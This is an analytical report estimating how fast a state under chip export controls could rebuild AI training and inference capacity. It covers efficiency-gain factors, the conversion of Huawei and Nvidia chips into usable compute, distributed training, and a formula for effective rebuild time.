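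The paper's headline figures come from extending these lines far beyond the experiments. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. By the usual formula, the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a million times as much compute, and added the effects of other methods to estimate a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 91% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scales.

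A small error in the slope becomes a huge one when extrapolated this far. An appendix puts the transformer's total gain at 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues change the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer is certainly much better at scale, but the exact number is unreliable.

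Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the same projection to a fixed amount of compute. For training runs of 10^18 FLOP, efficiency improves only 155-fold from 2017 to 2025. It doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, so the annual gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold.

The 1.9 figure does not apply to a state just because it has few chips. A hundred H100s running at 30% of peak speed perform about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, roughly the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their figure of 21,400. Even a small stock therefore gets most of the benefit of the transformer, and the count for V4-Flash already includes that benefit.

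Future gains may help a rebuilding state less if they depend on large training runs. If the next important method helps only in runs above 10^26 FLOP, a state that trains at 10^24 will get little from it. Gains may also shrink as the compute requirement falls, because a method that cuts compute tenfold at 10^25 FLOP may cut it only fourfold at 10^24. This is another reason to use a lower factor for the second year than for the first. The first year seems to need no discount, because the catch-up rates already reflect what works in smaller runs.

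### Methods that hurt small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of method compute-dependent and compute-independent. They estimated each method's gain from published results, then tested several methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain of 2 means the method reaches the same loss with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more compute.

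| Method | What it changes | Type | Published results | 50M parameters | 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Each token relates to only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Parts of the attention step share memory | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
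| Rotary embeddings | A better way to mark each token's position | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Three independent methods together | The two above plus faster attention software | Independent | not estimated | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The compute-dependent methods wasted compute in the smaller model and saved or wasted little in the larger one. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because neither method beat the baseline. The gains from the compute-independent methods weren't constant, since their combined gain fell by half when the model doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues had little money for experiments. They stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although a full run takes about 600,000, and they could not test mixture-of-experts.

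The estimates disagree most about mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues put its training gain at about 2x. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 7x to 11x, but the 11x comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, and those models differ in many other ways. Forethought cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at only 10^20 FLOP.

Judging by the small tests, a state that copies a recipe from a large model into a much smaller one may find that parts of it do harm, and it will have to use some compute to find out which. This is one reason to keep the allowance for experiments even for a state with a good recipe.

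### How much compute the research takes

If new papers and models stop arriving, the state must find better methods itself. Barnett estimated how much compute such work has taken. He catalogued 36 pre-training methods that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, he added up the compute used by every model trained for the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

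Many of the methods took little compute to develop. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which a single H100 at 30% of peak speed could repeat in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and a short test is enough to show that they work. Barnett also considered limits on researchers' compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the methods, and so would a limit of eight H100s.

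Any state can get eight H100s, so Barnett's result suggests that isolation may not stop progress. However, he counted only the compute that the successful papers reported. He left out failed experiments, the earlier work each method built on, and later tests of whether it worked in large models. He also left out post-training, which now accounts for much of the improvement, and everything that closed developers keep secret. On the other hand, limits on compute might have slowed research less than his count suggests, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

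The compute needed to develop a method is also rising. Among methods that took a significant amount of compute, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median method will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A state with 1,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would need 39 days to develop one such method. It could develop nine a year if every experiment succeeded and it used its chips for nothing else.

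Josephson, who worked on the tests with small copies of GPT-2, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers have.

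Barnett reports that the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, which is a problem for Josephson's argument. But such a discovery is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Forethought points out that a method whose advantage grows with scale is easier to notice in larger runs, so a developer with 100,000 chips could spot it even in a clumsy version. A state with 1,000 chips might test the same idea, see a 1.2-fold gain and drop it.

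Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with ten times less compute. A state with 1,000 H100s has about a hundredth of a leading developer's compute, so applying the 40% slowdown once for each tenfold reduction leaves it with 36% of the speed. An annual efficiency gain of f then becomes f^0.36, which reduces a gain of 3 times to 1.5, 10 to 2.3 and 30 to 3.4.

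This calculation extends a guess about a tenfold cut to a hundredfold one. It also assumes, in the state's favor, that the state has as many good researchers as a leading developer and that one developer alone could keep up with the whole field.

### Letting AI systems do the research

A state short of researchers might use AI systems in their place. Forethought models a company whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. It estimates that software progress would at first speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It also estimates a probability of about 60% that better software alone would then give the company more than three years of AI progress in less than one year.

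This would change any estimate of rebuild time, because a state could in principle keep reducing its compute requirement without buying chips or using foreign research. Forethought calls its model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The model also leaves out pauses for safety checks or for people to understand what the AI has done.

The larger problem for a state is that the company in the model has a frontier developer's chips. In the model, research output depends on two inputs multiplied together:

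R = (labour)^a × (compute for experiments)^(1−a)

The speed of progress is proportional to R^λ, where λ is less than 1 if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Automated researchers run on chips, so a state with a hundredth of the chips has about a hundredth of the labour and a hundredth of the experiments, and R falls about a hundredfold whatever the value of a. If λ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, progress slows by a factor of 10, and the median speed-up of 8 becomes 0.8 times today's speed. If λ is 1, progress slows by a factor of 100, to 0.08 times today's speed.

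Labour may not be the scarcest input. At the output per chip for the longest inputs, 100 GB200 chips could run about 400 agents, each writing 35 tokens a second, so the state would soon have more ideas than it could test. Josephson's argument is strongest here, because a small stock of chips may be unable to run the experiments that reveal the largest gains. Davidson's objection also applies, because a tireless automated researcher might be good at extrapolating from small tests. The dispute will probably remain open until somebody automates a laboratory and measures the result.

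For now, an analyst should allow for automated research only if the state has a model that can do it, and even then should change the high factor much more than the middle one.

### Adjusting the factor for the state in question

The factors below are judgements about training a model of fixed capability, and an analyst with better information about a particular state should change them. The upper estimate for repeating V4-Flash is 580,000 chip-days today, and the last column gives that estimate after one year at the middle factor.

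| State | Low | Middle | High | Chip-days after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 3 | 10 | 30 | 58,000 |
| Isolated, no frontier model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 290,000 |
| Isolated, holds a frontier model | 1 | 3 | 10 | 193,000 |

**A connected state** can read new papers, download new models and reach foreign AI services, if only through resellers. Its compute requirements therefore fall at the same rate as the rest of the field's, even under a chip embargo. Publication delays don't lower the factor, because the count for V4-Flash already starts from published methods and later gains depend on how fast new ones appear. If leading developers stop publishing, the state can still gain from recruitment, distillation and its own research, and a middle factor of 4 or 5 seems reasonable.

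**An isolated state** depends on its own research. The middle and high factors come from the calculation for 1,000 chips, rounded down because that calculation overestimates what the state could achieve. The low factor of 1 means the state finds nothing useful while it builds, which is quite possible if its engineers are busy getting the chips to work. For running a finished model, the usual factor of 3 a year should fall to between 1 and 1.5, because the state gets no new models to switch to.

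**A state that holds a frontier model** needs a training factor only if it still trains something, for example a smaller model that takes less compute to run. It can then use the frontier model as a teacher, but most of the saving comes only once, so the middle factor is only 3. The high factor of 10 assumes the model does most of the research and keeps pace with the whole field as it is today. If the state is also connected, the connected factors apply, with more weight on the high one.

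Analysts should be cautious about calling a state isolated. Chinese companies apparently held millions of conversations with a model that no one would sell them access to. To be isolated, a state would have to lose its internet links, its foreign partners and its supply of open-weight models all at once. It may also see the cutoff coming and stockpile models, papers and distilled data beforehand.

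If isolation begins partway through, the connected rate applies first and the isolated rate applies afterward. Suppose a state's compute requirement falls by a factor of 10 per year during six connected months, then by a factor of 2 per year during six isolated months. The total reduction is a factor of 10^0.5 × 2^0.5, or about 4.5. This lowers the requirement from 580,000 chip-days to about 130,000, with most of the reduction in the first six months.

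## Converting weaker or fewer chips into usable compute

The estimates so far are in chip-days on H800s running DeepSeek's software. A rebuilding state will probably have different chips, such as Huawei's Ascends, older Nvidia chips or a small number of newer ones. To convert the requirement into days on those chips, the analyst has to work out each cluster's usable compute, which is what its chips deliver on a real task.

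### Why chip counts and peak speeds mislead

Two chips with the same name can differ a lot. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 with different numbers of processor cores and different amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the parts meet the full specification, and Huawei pairs the weaker processors with the weaker memory. Chip counts can also be ambiguous, because an Ascend 910C holds two processors in one package and engineers sometimes count each processor as a chip. A cluster of 1,000 chips may therefore contain only 500 packages.

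A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units are always busy, but in training they spend much of the time waiting for data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, who trained V4-Pro further on 910Cs, started at 11.67% of peak with published software and reached 34.22% after improving it, almost tripling the speed of the same hardware.

The conversion is a multiplication:

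Usable compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × run time

A chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it achieves must refer to the same number format. An H800 training V3 delivered about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 17% of its 8-bit peak but 35% of its 16-bit peak. (The earlier figure of 23% for V3 assumes the lower 8-bit peak of a slower version of the H800.) Multiplying the 16-bit peak by 17% would underestimate the chip's usable compute by about half.

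### Two clusters with the same peak

On paper, 3,000 Ascend 910Cs, counted as packages, have almost the same 16-bit peak performance as 1,000 B200s, a recent Nvidia chip. Each 910C peaks at roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second and each B200 at roughly 2.3 × 10^15, so the two clusters total about 2.4 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

The Shenzhen results give a low and a high figure for the share of peak performance that the 910Cs reach. The B200s' share can be calculated from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a 72-billion-parameter model. Each group of eight B200s processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes. By the usual formula, that took 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP, or 5.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which is 23% of peak.

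For the 910Cs with unimproved software, a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) gives

3,000 × 8 × 10^14 × 0.12 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Cluster | Share of peak | Usable compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Days to pre-train V4-Flash | H800-days per chip-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 910Cs, published software | 12% | 2.2 × 10^24 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 910Cs, improved software | 34% | 6.3 × 10^24 | 35 | 0.79 |
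| 1,000 B200s | 23% | 4.1 × 10^24 | 55 | 1.54 |

The last column converts the compute requirement to each type of chip. The upper estimate for repeating V4-Flash, 580,000 chip-days on H800s, becomes about 380,000 on B200s, 730,000 on 910Cs with well-tuned software and 2.1 million on 910Cs with poorly tuned software. The 3,000 910Cs would therefore take eight months if the software is well tuned and almost two years if it isn't.

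These rates apply best to pre-training. Much of the 580,000 is for experiments and reinforcement learning, where a chip's memory speed often matters more than its FLOP. The 34% was also achieved by a specialist team on one model, so a state that has just received its first Ascends should start nearer to 12%.

### What a FLOP count hides

**Memory.** Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. The usual training method stores a working copy of each parameter, a more precise copy, and two running averages of how the parameter has been changing. If the working copy uses 2 bytes and the others use 4 each, training needs 14 bytes per parameter, compared with the half byte assumed earlier for inference. V4-Flash then needs about 4 TB and V4-Pro about 22 TB. The Shenzhen team had 64 GB per processor, so a single copy of this data would fill about 60 processors for Flash and 350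 for Pro, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to store. A smaller cluster has to keep some of the data in slower memory, however many FLOP it can perform.

**Links between chips.** Chips that share a model have to exchange results at every step. When the Shenzhen team profiled V4-Pro before making most of its improvements, communication took 52.2% of the time the processors were working. Some of this overlapped with calculation, so less time was lost than that figure suggests. A share of peak performance measured on one cluster already includes the effect of that cluster's communication, and it can drop on a larger cluster or one with slower links.

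**Reliability.** In ordinary training, one failed chip stops all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) calculates the time between failures in a cluster as the time between failures of one chip divided by the number of chips. Under the paper's deliberately harsh assumption of one interruption per chip per year, 3,000 chips have an interruption about every three hours. If each interruption stops the run for 20 minutes, the run loses about a tenth of its time. In the paper's simulations, a cluster of 1.2 million chips did useful work only 58% of the time, even though it could continue without the failed parts.

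No rebuilding state will have a million chips soon. It is more likely to lose time because inexperienced staff take a day to restart a training run that DeepSeek would restart in minutes. The analyst can subtract this lost time from the run time, unless the share of peak performance already accounts for it, as the figure for V3 does.

### How software loosens these limits

Lower-precision arithmetic is faster and uses less memory. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so the same memory holds twice as many numbers and the same link carries twice as many. In training V3, DeepSeek kept higher precision only for the steps where small errors would do damage. The gain depends on the chip having circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

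Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, such as V3, reduce calculation but not memory use. They also add traffic between chips, because each token has to go to the chips that hold its experts. Sparse models suit a state whose chips have plenty of memory but little computing power, provided the links between them can carry the traffic.

That traffic was DeepSeek's main difficulty, because Nvidia had cut the H800's chip-to-chip links to 400 GB per second, from 900 on the H100. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes several ways around this:

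- It restricted each token to experts on at most four machines of eight chips each. The data crosses the slower network between machines only once, and the faster links inside the receiving machine pass it on.
- It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication.
- It scheduled the work so that chips calculate while data is in transit. In this method, called DualPipe, the chips process two streams of data through the model in opposite directions, and each stream fills the other's gaps.

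The Shenzhen team considered a version of DualPipe and rejected it. DualPipe makes every chip hold two pieces of the model, which roughly doubles the memory needed for parameters, and the team's processors were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 GB. Huawei's links between chips are also fast, so the expert traffic that DualPipe overlaps with computation took up only 14.5% of their communication time. A state can't simply copy V3's training method onto a different chip, because DeepSeek designed it around the H800's slower links between chips.

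Most of the team's gains came from reducing waste inside each chip. More than half of the operations in a training step finished in under 20 millionths of a second, and more of the chip's work went into loading and storing numbers than calculating with them. Merging chains of small operations made one common step almost nine times as fast. The team also moved training's running averages for each parameter into the host computer's ordinary memory and fetched each portion just before the chip needed it. An AI agent did some of the tuning, so a state with a capable coding model may be able to shorten this work. The team has released its configurations and plans to release the optimised code, which would let others start well above 12%.

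### Training across separate sites

A state may have chips spread across several data centres, none of them large enough for a whole training run. Ordinary training does not work well across distant sites because they would have to exchange data at every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, has each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue training from the merged model.

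Covenant-72B is the largest of the published runs of this kind that Lidin and colleagues compared. It used a related method to train across up to 20 contributors, each with at least eight B200s, over ordinary internet connections. After every 20 minutes of training, the sites spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the chips were calculating about 94.5% of the time. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, reached about 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

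| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the formula (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's largest DiLoCo test in the 2026 paper | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 × 10^21 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |

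Covenant-72B took about a fifth as much compute as V4-Flash. It is roughly as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, scoring higher on a broad knowledge test (67.1% to 65.6%) and lower on some tests of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues used about half as many training tokens as Meta, so the method does not seem to have reduced quality much. The model is still far behind current ones.

Google's tests were smaller but more careful. Its engineers trained the same models with and without DiLoCo and got about the same scores, up to 9 billion parameters for dense models and 3.8 billion active parameters for sparse ones. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, they also combined two generations of Google chips without losing quality, which matters for a state with a mixed stock of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports second-hand on a larger run that trained a 12-billion-parameter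 model across four American regions.

Memory is a harder limit than bandwidth here because each DiLoCo site needs room for a full copy of the model. By the earlier count, a site would need about 60 processors with 64 GB each for V4-Flash and 350 for V4-Pro. *Agora* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by splitting the model among contributors. Pluralis Research used it to train Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, but that model is very small by current standards.

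An analyst can reasonably assume that a state could combine sites for a training run of up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training V4-Flash across sites is plausible, but nobody has shown it publicly, and training V4-Pro that way is speculative. Separate sites are much less of a problem for inference and small experiments, which don't need to run as one job.

### What Huawei's chips have been shown to do

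On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced on social media that a team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, names Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research bodies as partners. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes Huawei as the leader. The city government has an interest in China's chip industry, and no independent group has confirmed its claim.

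Post-training only adjusts an already pre-trained model. The Shenzhen team updated all of V4-Pro's parameters, which is harder than updating a small part of them. *SLAI T-Rex* appeared a month later and is probably the technical account of the same project. It describes how the team specialised the model in operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and transport, and raised its average score on four tests from 70% to 77%. One stage is called "continued pre-training", but it trains DeepSeek's finished model on extra text.

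The amount of training was also small. The team's evidence of stability is a run in which 128 processors trained V4-Flash for 800 steps on at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many. By the formula, the stability run took about as much compute as two H800s deliver in a day.

The project does show that a model of this size fits on 910Cs and that the chips can reach a good share of their peak performance. The calculation in each step is much the same in pre-training, so the 34% is useful evidence for pre-training too. But the project does not show that thousands of 910Cs can work together for weeks without the run failing. The team also left the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 for future work.

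DeepSeek's next model, V5, may provide a better test of the conversion for Chinese chips. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The report relies on unnamed industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip. If DeepSeek completes the training and publishes the chip-hours, that figure would replace much of the guesswork in the conversion.

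The newest evidence concerns inference. The Chinese state newspaper's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* describes DeepSeek's release on 1 December of the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash for customers on Ascend 950s. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* compares the 950DT, the version built for training and for writing text, with Nvidia's GB200, though a consumer technology site is a weak source for this. The 950DT has only 17% of the GB200's peak 8-bit speed, but it writes text about 30% as fast because writing depends mostly on memory and links, where Huawei is closer to Nvidia. It reads prompts about a third as fast, which TecnoAndroid counts among its limitations.

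If those figures hold, the state that needed 500 GB200 chips to screen 2 billion messages a day would need about 1,500 to 1,700 950DTs, compared with 2,900 if estimated from peak speed alone. TecnoAndroid expects the gap in raw speed to remain for pre-training, so an analyst should use separate conversion rates for screening and pre-training.

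## Calculating the effective rebuild time

Once the requirement and the deliveries are measured in the same kind of chip, an analyst can calculate when the deliveries will be enough to meet the requirement. The formula below is illustrative, not a published model. The delivery rates in the examples are invented, and an analyst would need to replace them with figures for the state in question.

### The formula

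The upper estimate for repeating DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 580,000 chip-days on H800s. To do that work in three months, a state needs about 6,360 H800s. If it can get 1,270 a year, it needs five years of deliveries. These five years are t0, the rebuild time before adding any fixed delay.

1. The first chips start running after a fixed delay of L years. At time t, the state has therefore received t − L years of deliveries.
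2. Today the state needs t0 years of deliveries. After t years it needs only t0 × f^(−t), where f is the annual efficiency factor.
3. The state has enough chips when the two amounts are equal:

t − L = t0 × f^(−t)

The value of t that solves this is the effective rebuild time. An analyst can find it by trial. Suppose t0 is 5, L is 0 and f is 3. After one year, the state has one year of deliveries and needs 5/3, or 1.67. After a year and a half, it has 1.5 and needs 0.96. The answer lies between them, and a few more guesses give 1.26 years. Software that includes the Lambert W function (the inverse of w × e^w) gives the answer directly:

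t = L + W(t0 × ln f × f^(−L)) / ln f

### What better methods shorten

This table gives the effective rebuild time in years when t0 is 5. The columns are for different fixed delays.

| f | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.74 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 2.01 |
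| 30 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 2.00 |

With no fixed delay, going from f = 1 to f = 3 saves 3.7 years, while going from 3 to 60 saves only another 0.7. Whether the state gets the gains at all therefore matters more than whether the low or high estimate of f is right. At f = 3, the state is ready once it has about 1,600 chips, a quarter of what it would need today.

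Better methods can't shorten the fixed delay. With L = 1 and f = 20, the state waits a year for its first chips and then needs only eight more weeks of deliveries. Because the requirement falls during the wait, a one-year delay adds only about half a year to the total. A second year of delay adds more, between 0.6 years at f = 3 and 0.9 years at f = 30, because little accumulation time is left to save by then.

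Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough values for L, depending on what the state has to do. Buying $30 million to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and constructing a data centre takes one to two years. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. The 6,360 H800s would cost about $190 million at $30,000 each, so half a year is a fair starting point if someone is willing to sell them. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a determined builder can beat the typical times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the build time of gigawatt-scale data centres at 2.1 years, but a data centre for 6,360 chips would be far smaller.

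### How much slower deliveries help

Export controls and seizures reduce the number of chips that arrive each year, which raises t0. With no fixed delay, the effective rebuild time in years is:

| t0 | f = 3 | f = 10 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 1.22 | 0.91 |

Halving the deliveries doubles t0, but it delays the rebuild by no more than the time the requirement takes to halve, which is 7.6 months at f = 3 and 3.6 months at f = 10. After that delay, the state needs only half as many chips as it would have needed at the original rebuild time, and it has had longer to collect them.

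Epoch AI puts Huawei's compute output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and says it could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Suppose a state that depends on Huawei has a t0 of 5 years, and the loss of foreign memory cuts the state's chip deliveries to a quarter. Its t0 rises to 20 years, but its effective rebuild time rises by only 0.8 years at f = 3 and 0.4 years at f = 10.

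Errors in t0 shrink in the same way when converted to effective rebuild time. If the state gets 1,270 Ascend 910Cs a year instead of H800s, t0 is 6.3 years with well-tuned software and about 18 years with poorly tuned software. At f = 3, the effective rebuild times are 1.4 and 2.0 years. Poorly tuned software therefore adds about twelve years to t0 but only about seven months to the effective rebuild time.

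The choice of reference model can shift t0 even more. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Basing the requirement on Llama instead of V3 would make t0 at least eleven times as large. If t0 rose from 5 years to 55, the effective rebuild time at f = 3 would rise from 1.26 years to 2.7. An analyst should start from the most efficient model that has the capability, since the state will copy that one.

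### Adding the training run

A state that wants to train a model also has to wait for the training to finish. In the example, training takes three months, so at f = 3 the state has its model after 1.51 years instead of 1.26. Better methods published during the run mostly come too late to shorten it, because the developer chooses the training recipe at the start.

But the length of the run is a choice. The state could do the same work with half as many chips in six months and start earlier. Four astronomers and a co-author at the University of Arizona studied a similar choice in 1999, half in jest. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked whether a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer now or wait for a faster one. If a calculation takes N months on today's machines, speed doubles every 18 months and the researcher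 waits s months, the calculation finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting shortens the total time only if N is more than 26 months. For a state with a fixed set of chips and improving methods, f replaces the doubling, and the limit becomes 12 / ln f months. That is 10.9 months at f = 3, 5.2 at f = 10 and 3.5 at f = 30. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rule for AI developers working to a deadline. With newer figures of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware, Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months. A state that cannot get newer chips gains nothing from the hardware trend, so 10.9 months is a better limit for such a state.

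Suppose a state has 2,048 H800s and no more on the way. If it started now, the 580,000 chip-days would take 9.3 months. At f = 3, it should start at once. At f = 10, it would finish sooner if it waited three months before starting, for a total of 8.2 months.

A state that is still receiving chips has more options. One year of deliveries, 1,270 H800s, would need 1.25 years to do 580,000 chip-days of work. If the state starts after s years with the chips it has by then, it finishes after

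s + 1.25 × f^(−s) / s years.

The state can also add chips during the run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with engineering effort. It then finishes after √(s² + 2.5 × f^(−s)) years. The table gives the finishing time for the best choice of s, assuming no fixed delay.

| f | Wait, then train for three months | Best run with the chips in hand | Best run with new chips joining |
|---|---|---|---|
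| 1 | 5.25 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A state with no efficiency gains would train for longer on fewer chips instead of waiting five years to collect 6,360. It would finish in about two years, or less if new chips could join the run. The simple formula gives a large saving between f = 1 and f = 3 mainly because it fixes the run at three months. With new chips joining, going from f = 1 to f = 3 saves only 0.3 years, and going from f = 3 to f = 30 saves 0.45 years.

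The shorter times assume that the state can keep a small cluster working on one job for many months, which an inexperienced team may not manage. But most of the 580,000 chip-days are for experiments and post-training, which a state can begin with its first few hundred chips. For training, an analyst should therefore treat the last column as the shortest plausible time and the simple formula as an upper estimate. The choice between them hardly matters when f is 10 or more.

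### Matching a frontier that keeps moving

For a state that needs parity with a rival, f cancels out and the requirement grows with the frontier's training compute, about fivefold a year. With no fixed delay, the state catches up when

t = t0 × 5^t

Here t0 is the number of years of deliveries needed to match today's frontier. The equation has a solution only if t0 is at most 1 / (e × ln 5), or about 0.23 years, where e is 2.718. If a state needs more than twelve weeks of deliveries to match today's frontier, it will never catch up with the advancing frontier at a steady delivery rate. If t0 is 0.2, the state catches up after about four months, stays level or ahead until the end of the first year, and then falls behind again.

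A fixed delay makes this much harder because the frontier moves while the state waits. With L = 0.5, t0 has to be under 37 days, and with L = 1 it has to be under 17 days.

For a frontier run on 100,000 H100s, the limit of 0.23 years requires deliveries of at least 437,000 H100s a year, which is a lot even for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI, one of the five largest American developers, was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100s in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total grew from about 386,000 to 1.7 million during that year, so it would have exceeded the required rate.

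Faster-growing deliveries would help only a little. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the state's deliveries grew at that rate, the limit on t0 would rise from 0.23 to 0.33 years. If deliveries instead stayed steady and frontier training compute grew more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, the limit would be 0.40 years.

Accepting a lag helps far more. When f is 3, a state content to stay one year behind needs about a fifteenth of the compute it would need for parity. Its limit on t0, still measured against today's frontier, rises to 3.4 years. In the example, it needs 29,000 H100s a year instead of 437,000. Before concluding that a state can never catch up, an analyst should check whether it would settle for last year's frontier.

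### Running a model the state already holds

For a state that already has a suitable model, the original formula applies, with t0 calculated from the number of chips needed for inference. In the table, the state is assumed to get 1,000 GB200s a year with no fixed delay, and the chip counts are those worked out earlier for four jobs. Efficiency factors of 1 and 1.5 suit an isolated state, and 3 suits a connected one.

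| Job | Chips needed today | f = 1 | f = 1.5 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy of Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |
| Screening 2 billion messages a day, short verdicts | 500 | 0.50 years | 0.42 years | 0.34 years |
| The same, with long reasoning | 10,000 | 10 years | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |
| A million instances reading 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write | 20,000 | 20 years | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |

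The small jobs finish so quickly that the fixed delay makes up nearly all of the effective rebuild time, and better methods barely shorten it. A government that already has a few hundred unlocked chips in its ministries and universities may have no delay. For the large jobs, both f and isolation matter a great deal. Cutting a state off from new models adds 1.4 to 8.4 years to the time it needs for screening with long reasoning.

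Unlike training, which gives nothing until it is finished, inference is useful from the first chip. After three months at f = 3, the state screening messages with short verdicts has 250 of the 380 chips it needs, so it can already read about two-thirds of the messages. An analyst should therefore ask how much of the job would be enough to do harm. A few weeks of deliveries might be enough to read the messages of one city or one opposition party.

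Later efficiency gains also apply to chips the state already has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that more efficient inference immediately reduces the compute needed to run a model, whereas a better training algorithm helps only from the next training run. A year after the start, the state in the example would have 1,000 chips but need only 167 for message screening. It could use the rest for longer reasoning or more copies of the model.

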